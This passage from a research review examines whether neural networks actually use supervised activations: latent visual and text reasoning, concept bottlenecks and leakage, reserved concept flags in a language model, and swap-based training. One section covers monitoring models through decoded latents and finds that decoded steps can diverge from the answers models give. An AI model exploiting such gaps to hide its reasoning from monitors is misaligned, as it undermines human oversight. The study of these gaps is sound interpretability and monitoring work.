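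The errors were more common when W had to change a network's similarity pattern a lot. Restricting W made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices. This study used choices rather than neural recordings, so the size of the problem may differ for brains. But W leaves every earlier layer unchanged, so, like a projector in distillation, it can improve the fit without the network learning new features. To find out whether human judgments can install new features, researchers need to train the network's own layers on the judgments, then compare its activations with people's choices without fitting another W.

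## When a hidden state is trained to hold a reasoning step, does the model use it?

Activation targets such as a teacher's features or a brain's responses describe the input that a network is processing, but a target can also describe a step towards an answer. Language models usually work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. In latent reasoning, the model produces a short series of hidden states instead of words. The model often doesn't use these states, even though they come between the question and the answer.

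### How latent visual reasoning works

Some steps in reasoning about pictures, such as imagining a rotated shape, are hard to put into words. Latent visual reasoning lets a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, take these steps in its hidden states:

1. The model reads the image and the question, then emits a marker that starts latent reasoning.
2. Normally, the model would turn its last hidden state into a word and take that word as its next input. Here it takes the hidden state itself as the next input, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often 6 to 12.
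3. It emits an end marker and goes back to writing words.

Researchers call these hidden states latents. Their targets come from a helpful intermediate image in the training data. If the question is about the colour of a cyclist's helmet, this might be a close-up of the helmet. A vision encoder turns the close-up into K vectors, z*₁ to z*ₖ, which are the correct latents. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, give the loss shared by four models of this kind:

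total loss = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | earlier words, z, x) + γ × (1/K) Σ d(ẑₖ, z*ₖ)

This is the usual template, with γ in place of λ. The task loss measures how well the model predicts each of the T words yₜ from x (the image and question) and the latents z. In the activation loss, ẑₖ is a latent the model produced, and d is a squared error or cosine distance.

The latents z in the first term can be either the correct ones or the model's own. Feeding in the correct latents teaches the model to answer from latents that may be better than any it produces itself. The task loss then treats the latents as fixed inputs, so it sends no gradient back through the model's own predictions ẑₖ. Feeding in the model's own latents matches how the model runs after training and lets the task loss train them, but if they are uninformative early in training, the model may learn to ignore them. Of the four models,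 LVR and LanteRn train on correct latents, while Monet trains on its own.

### Replacing the latents barely changes the answers

Viveiros and colleagues tested published versions of LVR, LanteRn, Monet and a fourth model, ILVR, on two benchmarks, BLINK for spatial reasoning and V* for fine detail. They replaced the models' latents with zeros, random noise or the encoding of part of an unrelated image, or skipped them altogether. For every model on each benchmark, at least one of these interventions kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal. LVR's accuracy on BLINK even rose from 68% to 76% when zeros replaced its latents.

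Some interventions did lower accuracy. Skipping the latents reduced ILVR's accuracy on V* from 63% to 46%, but replacing them with zeros gave 65%. Zeros contain no information about the image, so ILVR's accuracy must have depended on having something in those positions, but not on any particular content. The benchmarks are small, with 265 and 191 questions, but the result also held on 3,000 questions from VisCoT, the main source of training data for three of the models. For every model, at least one intervention did not significantly lower accuracy.

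Replacing the models' own latents with the correct ones raised accuracy on VisCoT by at most four points. That largest gain was for LVR, which went from 73% to 77% but reached 78% with no latents. This suggests that the problem was not simply that the models' own latents were too poor to be useful.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* that the latents depend little on the input. They ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from several benchmarks and compared the latents at each position. The latents were very similar across images and questions, and became more alike with each step. Replacing all of Monet's latents with one fixed vector raised accuracy on V* by 0.5 points and lowered it by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks.

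Li and colleagues also wrote 30 new questions about the image regions that Monet's latents should have described. Given only the latents, Monet did worse than a model guessing from the text of the question. With the original image, it answered 76.7% correctly.

Latent reasoning can still improve a model's accuracy, but the improvement may not come from what the latents contain. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) found that most of the gain in a strong latent model did not require those contents. Its experiments suggest that this gain came from the markers around the latents, the answer format and the way attention moves information.

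### Redundant targets

Viveiros and colleagues argue that models bypass their latents because most of the intermediate images in the training data are crops of the original image, which the model already has as input. The task loss therefore does little to make the model start using the latents, as with the unused coordinate whose output weight stays at zero. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) adds that bypass is stable, because once the answer no longer depends on the latents, the task loss sends almost no useful gradient through them.

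To test this explanation, Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on different data, first using ordinary images and then masking the relevant region in each original image. They kept that region in the intermediate image, so only the latents contained the missing information. As a control, they trained models with meaningless placeholder tokens in place of latents.

A third dataset used a more realistic step. The model sees a Tetris-like shape, a rotated copy of it and a second shape, and has to choose which of four pictures shows the second shape after the same rotation. The intermediate image shows the rotated second shape.

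| Latents supplied at test time | Ordinary images | Region masked | Rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| The model's own | not reported | not reported | 33% |
| From an unrelated intermediate image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Placeholder control | 79% | 59% | 34% |

On ordinary images, the correct latents worked no better than placeholders. When the region was masked, they raised accuracy by about 15 points over placeholders, so the same design can learn to use its latents when the task requires them. Accuracy was still slightly below the 79% for ordinary images, probably because averaging the encoder's output into a few vectors loses detail.

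The rotation task does not artificially hide part of the picture, but its intermediate image nearly reveals the answer. A model with the correct latents only has to match that image to one of the four options. The 86% result is therefore good evidence that the model can use a latent, but weak evidence that it can reason with one.

### Collapse

With its own latents, the rotation model scored 33%, about the same as the placeholder control. It had learned to use the correct latents but not to produce them.

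Viveiros and colleagues found the same problem in the published models. For each of 300 VisCoT questions, they ranked the correct latents for all the questions by similarity to the latent the model produced. The correct latent for that question ranked first at most 3.3% of the time. It ranked in the top ten at most 10% of the time, and chance would put it there 3.3% of the time. In most of the models, the latents produced for different questions were far more alike than the correct latents were. LVR's latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.22 for the correct ones.

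Errors can accumulate because each latent is an input to the next. In LVR, similarity between the model's latent and the correct one fell from 0.48 at the first position to 0.43 at the seventh. Replacing the first six latents with the correct ones raised similarity at the seventh to 0.48. Accumulated errors can therefore explain the decline, but not the low similarity at the first position, which has no earlier latents.

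The activation loss may encourage collapse. In the rotation data, the correct latents for different questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. If they all had length 1, always predicting their average would give a mean squared error of about 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, compared with 1 for predicting zeros. A model could remove about 90% of the loss this way without working out any rotations.

Writing the step in words may avoid this problem, because a model can't output the average of two words. Li and colleagues replaced the intermediate images in Monet's training data with written descriptions of what they showed. The resulting model, CapImagine, beat Monet by 4.0 points on one benchmark and 4.9 on another. Describing the intermediate images in text was therefore useful, even though using them as latent targets had done little for Monet. The longer written reasoning could also have helped.

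### Making the answer depend on the latents

One way to keep the model from bypassing the hidden state is to remove the other routes from image to answer. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) does this gradually during training by blocking the answer's attention to the image and question. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, remove the routes permanently. Their model, CVRR, is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and runs the image and question through the first 21 layers, by which point the question's activations contain much of the visual information. One shared layer then updates these activations three times, rereading the image each time. CVRR then discards everything else that came from the image and passes only the updated activations to the remaining layers, which generate the answer.

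CVRR scored 81.2% on V*, slightly above the original model's 79.6%. Park and colleagues also retrained six earlier latent reasoning methods with the other image routes removed, and none scored above 39.8%. That is close to the 35.6% the original model's upper layers scored from the question alone, so the earlier methods' latents evidently carried little of the visual information needed.

Replacing CVRR's final latent state with noise reduced accuracy to 35.6%, and replacing it with the state from another question reduced it to 14.0%. Some loss was inevitable because the state is the model's only source of visual information. Swapping states between two images that shared a question but had different answers was more informative. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%, so the answers followed the visual content of the state.

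The repeated updates also contribute. Without them, V* accuracy was 75.4%, and on another benchmark, the share of matched image pairs for which the model got both questions right fell from 52.7% to 22.7%. But CVRR trains only on the answer and has no activation target. It shows a way to make a model use its latents, but doesn't determine which reasoning step each latent holds.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, require both use and content. They work on mathematics problems, and their targets come from pictures of the written solution. Two earlier systems of this kind each met only one requirement:

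- RoT used its latents, but their content didn't matter. Deleting them cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, yet latents from a different problem gave 42%.
- DLR had latents from which a decoder could recover intermediate reasoning, but its answers bypassed them. Deleting them lowered accuracy only from 53% to 51%.

CALR adds a loss for each requirement. A frozen reader that isn't given the question has to produce the answer from the latents, so it can't take the usual shortcut. A second frozen network, built to read text in images, has to recover the written solution from the same latents. The finished model is given the question when it answers, but during training it sometimes has to answer without it.

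With 32 latents, CALR answered 63.8% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 37.8% for RoT and 48.0% for DLR. Written reasoning reached 81.2% but took about 127 tokens. Swapping in latents from another problem reduced CALR's accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though the model still had the right question. A decoder recovered 74% of a problem's intermediate values from its latents, compared with 7% of the values for other problems. These results are much stronger evidence than a low activation loss that the model uses its latents. But because the two tests are separate, they don't establish that the answer depends on the particular intermediate values the decoder recovers.

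*Mental Imagery That Matters* proposes a training loss that compares the model with a copy without access to the previous latent. The loss rewards predictions that differ from the copy's but stay close to a teacher's. The teacher term is important because RoT's answers would also differ from a latent-free copy's.

### Supervising each step in text problems

Latent reasoning began with text, where the amount of supervision varies more. Coconut gradually replaces written steps with latents and trains only on the remaining text. CODI also matches one hidden state, just before the answer, to the state the model has there after written reasoning. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, supervise every step. A decoder receives latent zₖ and has to write out step sₖ of the solution, which adds the loss

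step loss = −Σ log Q(sₖ | zₖ)

where Q is the probability the decoder gives to the correct text. Both this loss and the answer loss train the model's own latents, and the decoder is no longer needed afterwards.

Without step supervision, Coconut's accuracy collapsed to 12.5% in one run with five latents. The latents had become nearly identical and held mostly numbers. They had lost operators such as + and −. Step supervision prevented the collapse. In GPT-2, it raised Coconut's accuracy on school mathematics from 36.6% to 44.8% and its average on three other arithmetic datasets from 42.6% to 46.9%. CODI improved by only 0.6 points on school mathematics. The decoder has the same design as the language model, so, like a flexible projector, it might work out part of a step that the latent doesn't contain.

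In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger supervision makes a model rely on its latents. They added heavy noise to the latents just before the answer. The table gives Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy with and without the noise. CoLaR trains latents to match averaged groups of tokens from the written solution.

| Method | Arithmetic | Logic |
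|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% → 20.6% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% → 27.5% | 100% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% → 10.1% | 100% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% → 3.3% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | 61.7% → 0.03% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

With noise, the two methods with stronger supervision lost more of their accuracy on arithmetic, but not in GPT-2, where accuracy fell to 3.8% for Coconut and 7.1% for SIM-CoT. The noise was about a hundred times larger than a normal latent, so it could have disrupted the model in other ways. The small drops on logic are therefore more informative than the large ones on arithmetic. SIM-CoT hardly relied on its latents for logic, even though every step was supervised.

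The logic problems seem to have the same flaw as the cropped images, in that the model can solve them without the intermediate steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained models that could answer either directly or after latent reasoning. On logic, the two modes differed by at most 0.4 points. The advantage earlier studies credited to latent reasoning probably came from training on written solutions.

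Later training can also weaken the link between latents and steps. Coconut's training ends with examples in which latents replace most of the written steps. Cui and colleagues found that by then, if the model was made to stop after a few latents, it often gave an answer without writing out the remaining steps. Mixing examples from earlier stages into the later ones prevented this and raised GPT-2's accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%.

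### Does the answer follow the decoded steps?

Where latents matter, their contents often look like reasoning. On arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution in the latents for up to 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. But *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in a control model that had learned tokens in place of latents and never took its own hidden states as input. The control's tokens matched intermediate results more often than CODI's latents did. Yet removing them lowered accuracy only from 26.4% to 21.4%, while removing CODI's latents lowered it from 41.8% to 25.6%.

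Decoded steps can also disagree with the answer. In an example from *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026), a ship sails for three hours at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour. The steps decoded from the latents are correct (3 × 10 = 30 miles, then 30 / 6 = 5 hours), but the model answers 2.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tested whether a model uses the values its latents hold by pairing each question with a twin that has different values. In the paper's own model, the decoded latents showed the twin's values in 81% of pairs, but the answer also followed those values in only about 41%. For earlier methods, including CODI and Coconut, both happened in 6% to 16% of pairs. CODI's answers mostly followed the twin's values even though the decoded latents didn't show them, so its latents influenced the answer in ways the decoder missed.

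This matters for monitoring a model by reading its latents. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tried to detect when a model had relied on a hint in the question. In mathematics, monitors trained on decoded latents did about as well as those that read written reasoning, but in general question answering they did worse than a probe on the answer's activations. The probe was the most consistent method across tasks, whether or not the model's reasoning was latent.

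Swapping latents between problems gives the clearest evidence that SIM-CoT uses them for arithmetic. *SCIT* (2026) ran GPT-2 on a problem and on a version with different numbers, then copied the hidden state at the sixth latent step, and the stored values that later tokens attend to, from the second run into the first. GPT-2 switched to the changed problem's answer about 99% of the time, compared with about 3% when the state and values came from a random problem. However, the state may already hold the final answer by the sixth step. Testing whether the model uses the reasoning steps would require changing one intermediate value and checking whether the later steps and the answer change to match.

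## Can a named concept be written into a chosen place in a network?

The targets in latent reasoning are mostly vectors from another network, and their individual numbers have no names. Engineers sometimes want one unit to represent a named concept, such as "bone spur" in an x-ray, so that a doctor can read the value and correct it. They can label the concept in the training data and train the unit to match the labels. But the unit may also hold other information, and the rest of the network may not use the unit's value.

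### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks in which a layer of labelled units is the only route from the image to the answer. One part of the network, g, predicts a score for each concept from the image. Another part, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts, then joins them.
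- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, using the answer's loss plus λ times the concept loss.

In one application, networks graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use. The jointly trained network had a root mean square error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. In the other, networks identified 200 species of birds from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The joint network misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary one. But it got only 3.1% of the attributes wrong, while linear probes fitted to the ordinary network got 9.3% wrong. Supervision made the concepts much easier to read, with little loss of accuracy.

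Because f receives only the scores, a person can change its answer by correcting them. Replacing two of the ten x-ray scores with the true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The bird concepts also reduced errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute had appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a poor predictor of the attribute.

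In one version of the x-ray model, Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01. Replacing the scores with the true concepts then slightly increased the error, probably because f had come to rely on something in the scores other than the concepts.

### How extra information gets into a concept score

Researchers call this extra content leakage. Suppose a bone spur counts as present when its score is above 0.5. A network could give patients with spurs a score of 0.9 if their arthritis is severe and 0.7 if it is mild. It would classify every spur correctly, but f could also recover the severity from the score. A doctor who confirmed the spur by setting the score to 1 would erase that information.

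In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained x-ray models with only one concept unit, which was supposed to hold a single concept. Jointly trained models predicted the grade with errors of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, close to the 0.42 error with all ten units. Predicting the grade from the true value of the same concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80. Sequential training gave similar errors of 0.56 to 0.76, so joint training seemed to cause the lower errors.

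Concept scores can also leak extra information when the networks are trained sequentially. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It reached 69% accuracy, although the true concept labels were "no" for every image and would have allowed only 50%.

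The scores can carry this information because they vary even when the answer is always "no". For example, a 9 may get a slightly higher score than a 0 because it looks more like a 4. The second network learned to use such differences, although the first network had not been trained to preserve them.

Mahinpei and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but provided concept labels for only two of them. Those two labels determine the answer only when they agree, which is half the time, so a classifier using only these labels can reach an AUROC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained network with two concept units reached 0.999, and each unit also predicted the sign of the third quantity with an AUROC of about 0.75. The researchers added an unlabelled unit to represent the third quantity, but it did not reliably learn to do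 so.

### Measuring leakage and removing it

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss severe leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two networks that both perfectly predicted the concepts and the answers for a set of synthetic images. They then gave each network the true concepts in place of its own concept scores. One network was still as accurate as a classifier trained on the true concepts. The other, trained with a tenth of the weight on the concept loss, was 67.4 percentage points less accurate.

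Their measure of leakage for one concept is

leakage = max(0, [I(score; answer) − I(label; answer)] / H(answer))

where H is the uncertainty about the answer and I is how much of it a variable removes. If the true label removes 30% of the uncertainty and the score removes 80%, leakage is 0.5. Across eight datasets, the average of this measure had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced the scores. The estimates depend on the tools used. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that a related measure was more stable with some classifiers than with others.

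Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the labelled concepts were not enough to determine the answer and when f was too simple to compute the answer from them. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage, but never to zero.

A more direct remedy is to penalise the extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) gives each yes-or-no concept a fixed target activation, 3 for present and −3 for absent, and adds the squared distance from that target to the loss. The leaky spur detector's 0.9 and 0.7 would then both be errors, because every patient with a spur should get the same value.

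The table compares an ordinary joint bottleneck with their strictest version. Leakage here is the share of uncertainty about other task-relevant properties that the activations remove beyond what the concept labels reveal.

| Dataset | Leakage | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (synthetic scenes) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100% → 30.1% |
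| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |

In the synthetic datasets, the concepts carry little information about the answer, so the collapse in accuracy shows how much of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy came from leakage. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty removed very little of the leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is often a mistake. Most real concept sets are incomplete, so a network confined to them will be inaccurate. The alternative is to let other units carry the missing information, while making sure the network still uses the labelled ones. Espinosa Zarlenga's method adds the loss

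intervention loss = error in the answer when the true concepts replace the network's scores

In one experiment with bird data, the network had 22 concept units and 500 free ones, so it could easily have bypassed the concept units. Supplying the true concepts did not improve its answers when it was trained without the intervention loss, but improved them substantially when that loss was heavily weighted. Even without the true concepts supplied, the network was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for one restricted to the 22 concepts.

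Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each network. The network with free units shared an average of 4.31 of the five with the restricted network, even though it had 522 inputs. Two restricted networks that differed only in their random seed shared 4.45. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was 2.01.

A network can respond well to corrections without using its concepts as intended. Parisini and colleagues studied models that represent each concept with two vectors, one for present and one for absent. Correcting a concept selects one of the two. On two of five datasets, the vector that matched the true label carried more information about the answer than the other, so a correction could improve the answer by selecting the more informative vector. This objection doesn't apply to the 22 bird units, where a correction inserts only the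 label, but a person reading those units still sees only part of what determines the answer.

### Concept supervision in a large language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs trained with concept supervision in 2026. The company labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with a library of over 33,000 concepts. A concept layer sits between the model's last transformer layer and its output. The score for each possible next token is the sum of contributions from known concepts, features learned without labels, and a residual. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. As compute increased in smaller test models, concept predictions became more accurate and a larger share of the output passed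 through the concepts.

A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that the model might look interpretable even if its labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this because the output is a sum, so changing a concept's activation changes the token scores by a known amount. But the sum doesn't determine what the activation means. An activation labelled "medicine" could also carry information about the writer's tone, just as the score for "is a 4" carried information about odd and even digits.

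### Sixteen reserved dimensions

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) wrote concepts into a language model without a bottleneck. They used Phi-3-Mini, which has 32 layers that each output 3,072 numbers per token. They reserved 16 of these numbers as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. The other 3,056 were unconstrained, so the model had plenty of room to represent the same concepts there.

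Ye and Cui fine-tuned the whole model on about 50,000 synthetic texts, each labelled with the concepts needed to write it. A text could need the concept "dogs" without containing the word. Training had two stages:

1. At every layer, the researchers overwrote the 16 numbers with the correct flags, while the model trained on predicting text.
2. They stopped overwriting and added an activation loss, the squared difference between the model's own values and the correct flags. The weight of this loss increased gradually.

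After training, the flags were reliable from about layer 5 onward. Ye and Cui fitted new linear probes at layer 10 to see whether the model still represented the concepts elsewhere. The probes for the original model could use all 3,072 numbers, while those for the trained model could use only the 3,056 outside the flags.

| Concept | Original model | Trained model, without the flags |
|---|---|---|
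| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (control, no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The much smaller drop for finance suggests that the loss was mostly specific to the flagged concepts. The evidence would be stronger with more than one control concept, and with a comparison model fine-tuned on the same texts without flags. The texts varied the five concepts by design, so fine-tuning alone could have affected them more than finance. The other dimensions also kept a lot of information, especially about programming.

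The model became only slightly worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 on a set of Wikipedia articles.

The evidence that the flags control what the model writes consists mainly of sample completions. With the "animals" and "dogs" flags forced on, the model responded to a request for a funny story with one about a dog called Rover. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, the story had an owl and a squirrel. When asked for its favourite animal with "animals" off and "food" on, the model wrote about cooking instead. The examples are striking, but Ye and Cui give no success rate over a large set of prompts. They also don't compare the flags with steering an ordinary model along a direction it already has, or test whether the flags still work after further training without the activation loss.

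### Why did the model use the flags?

Ye and Cui argue that the model comes to depend on the flag because, once a feature is always available in one place, a second copy wastes capacity and training removes it. They also argue that the procedure doesn't require the model to use the flags, since the activation loss rewards only writing them correctly.

That describes the activation loss but leaves out the first stage, when the model had perfect flags and its ordinary text-prediction loss could train later layers to read them. Ye and Cui describe the plan as "first build dependence, then transfer responsibility".

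The flags also gave the model information it could not get from the prompt. The label applies to the whole text, so it can reveal a story's topic before the first word. Suppose a quarter of the stories that follow a given prompt are about dogs. Without a flag, the model can do no better than give a dog story a probability of 0.25, which adds −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 to the prediction loss whenever the story is about a dog. With the flag, that loss can fall almost to zero. Unlike the unused coordinate in the earlier toy network, the flag correlates with the output errors, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by connecting it.

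Another experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga, using an ordinary bird classifier with no concept loss, suggests how strong this effect can be. Training sometimes replaced the activations of 22 chosen units with the true values of 22 concepts. The classifier learned to respond to corrections of those units. When no values were inserted, each unit's activation still predicted its concept, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes this to later layers learning to read the concept from its unit, which makes encoding it there the simplest solution for earlier layers. Supplying correct values can therefore teach a network both to write a concept to a chosen unit and to read it from there.

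However, correct values alone are not enough. LVR and LanteRn also received correct visual latents during training but did not use them, because those latents mostly repeated part of an image the model already had as input.

| Supervised values | What later layers received in training | New information for them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in Phi-3-Mini | Correct flags, then the model's own | Yes, the topics of the text to come | Forcing the flags changes the text |
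| 22 bird concepts beside 500 free units | The network's own scores | No, the free units could hold the same | True concepts don't help |
| The same, with the intervention loss | True concepts as well as its own scores | Yes, the labels correct its mistakes | True concepts help |
| Visual latents, whole image visible | Correct latents | Little, the image already contains it | Replacing them hardly matters |
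| Visual latents, relevant region hidden | Correct latents | Yes, the hidden region | Replacing them lowers accuracy |

In these five cases, the network used the supervised values when training supplied correct values that improved its answers. Efficiency may still explain why the other copies of the flagged concepts faded, but they could also have faded because the prediction loss did little to preserve them once later layers read the flags.

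Ye and Cui's perplexity results don't fit a simple shortage of capacity. Reserving 64 dimensions raised perplexity to 12.04, and reserving 128 raised it to only 12.22. If every dimension were scarce, reserving the second 64 should have raised perplexity at least as much as reserving the first 64. Skipping the first stage and training with the activation loss alone would better test the efficiency explanation, but Ye and Cui report no such run.

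### Training on the effect of a swap

Inserting true concepts works when the engineer knows what number should stand for each one. Interchange intervention training needs only the role that a value should play. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The engineer writes a causal model, a small program with named intermediate values, and assigns each value to a place in the network. One training step works like this:

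1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the causal model on the source and record the intermediate value. Run it on the base with that value swapped in. The result is the target.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activation at the assigned place. Run it on the base with that activation swapped in.
4. Train the network to bring its output closer to the target.

In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, the causal model first computes S = i + j and then outputs S + k. If the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, then S is 9 in the source. Replacing the base's S with this value makes the causal model's output for the base 9 + 3 = 12.

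As before, the swap changes the first hidden unit, which holds i + j, from 3 to 9. With output weights of 0, 1 and 0, the network still outputs 6, so its squared error is (6 − 12)² = 36. The slope of this error with respect to the first weight is 2 × (6 − 12) × 9 = −108, so gradient descent raises that weight. An ordinary activation loss on the first unit gave no gradient. If the hidden units stay as they are, only the weights 1, 0 and 1 give the right output for every possible swap.

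The loss also trains the layers before the swap, because the activation taken from the source affects the output. If the error is zero for every swap, the network is guaranteed to follow the causal model at the assigned places. In practice, training uses only a sample of the swaps, so the method still needs testing on new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues tested interchange intervention training on three tasks. In one, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and one digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The method beat ordinary multitask training, which teaches a network to predict the intermediate values but not to use them. This directly compares supervising what an activation encodes with supervising its effect on the network's output.

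The method needs a causal model, which limits its use. Engineers can write one for arithmetic, but nobody has a short program for judging whether an answer is honest. Wu, Geiger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) by taking the targets from a teacher network. They swapped activations between inputs in the teacher, made the corresponding swap in a smaller student, and trained the student to produce the same output as the teacher. Adding this to ordinary distillation from BERT improved the student's text prediction and its results on several language tasks. The student can learn only the causal roles that the teacher has, some of which may rely on a substitute feature.

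### Stricter swaps and flexible maps

A network can pass every swap at the assigned places while other parts still affect its output in unintended ways. Suppose the adding network had two more units, both holding i, and the output added one and subtracted the other. Their effects would cancel in every normal run and in every swap of the network's original first unit. But if only the unit being added took its value from the input 4, 5, 6, the output would change from 6 to 9.

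Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the training stricter for *InterpBench*, a set of small transformers whose internal algorithms are known in advance, so they can be used to test methods for discovering how networks work. They also swapped activations at places that have no role in the causal model, and trained the output to stay the same. This would penalise the two extra units above. It also discourages the model from relying on hidden copies of a concept, which a loss on one location doesn't prevent.

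All these swaps happen at places chosen before training. Researchers who study an existing network often don't know where a concept is, so they train an alignment map that converts the activation into new coordinates. They swap one coordinate and convert the result back. The map may then perform computation that they attribute to the network.

This can happen even in the adding network with output weights of 0, 1 and 0, which only copies the total from its middle unit. The map can replace the middle unit's value with that value minus the third unit's, which equals (i + j + k) − k = i + j. For the base 1, 2, 3 this coordinate is 3, and for the source 4, 5, 6 it is 9. After the swap, converting back adds the base's third unit, so the middle unit becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The network outputs 12, as the causal model requires, so it passes the test even though the map did the subtraction and the addition.

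Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights, which could not complete sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. The swaps still produced the required answer 100% of the time.

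Swap tests at a fixed unit, such as the unit for one of the bird concepts, avoid this problem because they use no trained map. When a test does need a map, researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy also passes, the result is weak evidence of what training installed.

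## Where does a concept go when training penalises reliance on it?

Swap training teaches a network to use a concept. Engineers sometimes want a network not to use one, as with the résumé screener that encodes gender but should not score applicants by it. A reliance penalty only discourages the output from depending on the concept, so the activations can still encode it. In experiments by Fel and colleagues, they sometimes did, but in other runs the concept moved to a new direction, faded, or survived in a form that linear probes miss. The researchers work at Goodfire, which develops this kind of training and so has an interest in the results. Their paper also covers language models, but the vision and toy experiments show most clearly where a concept goes.

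### The reliance penalty

The penalty takes three steps to compute:

1. Compute the concept's difference of means, using examples that are otherwise as similar as possible, and scale it to length 1. This is the direction v.
2. For each training input, measure how much the output s changes when the activation z moves along v.
3. Square that number, average it over the inputs, and add it to the task loss with weight λ.

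Two versions of the second step matter most here:

gradient penalty = average of (∇s·v)²

gradient × input penalty = average of [(∇s·v) × (z·v)]²

The vector ∇s lists the slope of the output with respect to each number in the activation, so ∇s·v is the slope along the concept's direction. The term z·v is how far the activation lies along that direction. If the slope is 0.5 and the activation lies 2 units along v, the gradient penalty is 0.5² = 0.25 and the gradient × input penalty is (0.5 × 2)² = 1. Other versions change the activation along v, either by adding random noise or by replacing z·v with its value from another image (the "shuffle" penalty), and square the resulting change in the output.

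When the activations are fixed, the output is linear, and the network can do the task equally well without the concept, all these versions select the same solutions, and any positive λ is enough. The penalty should use the slope of the output rather than the slope of the loss, which Ross and colleagues penalised in 2017. With a squared error, the slope of the loss is the output's slope multiplied by the error, so it is zero whenever the network fits the training data perfectly, even if the network relies entirely on the unwanted concept.

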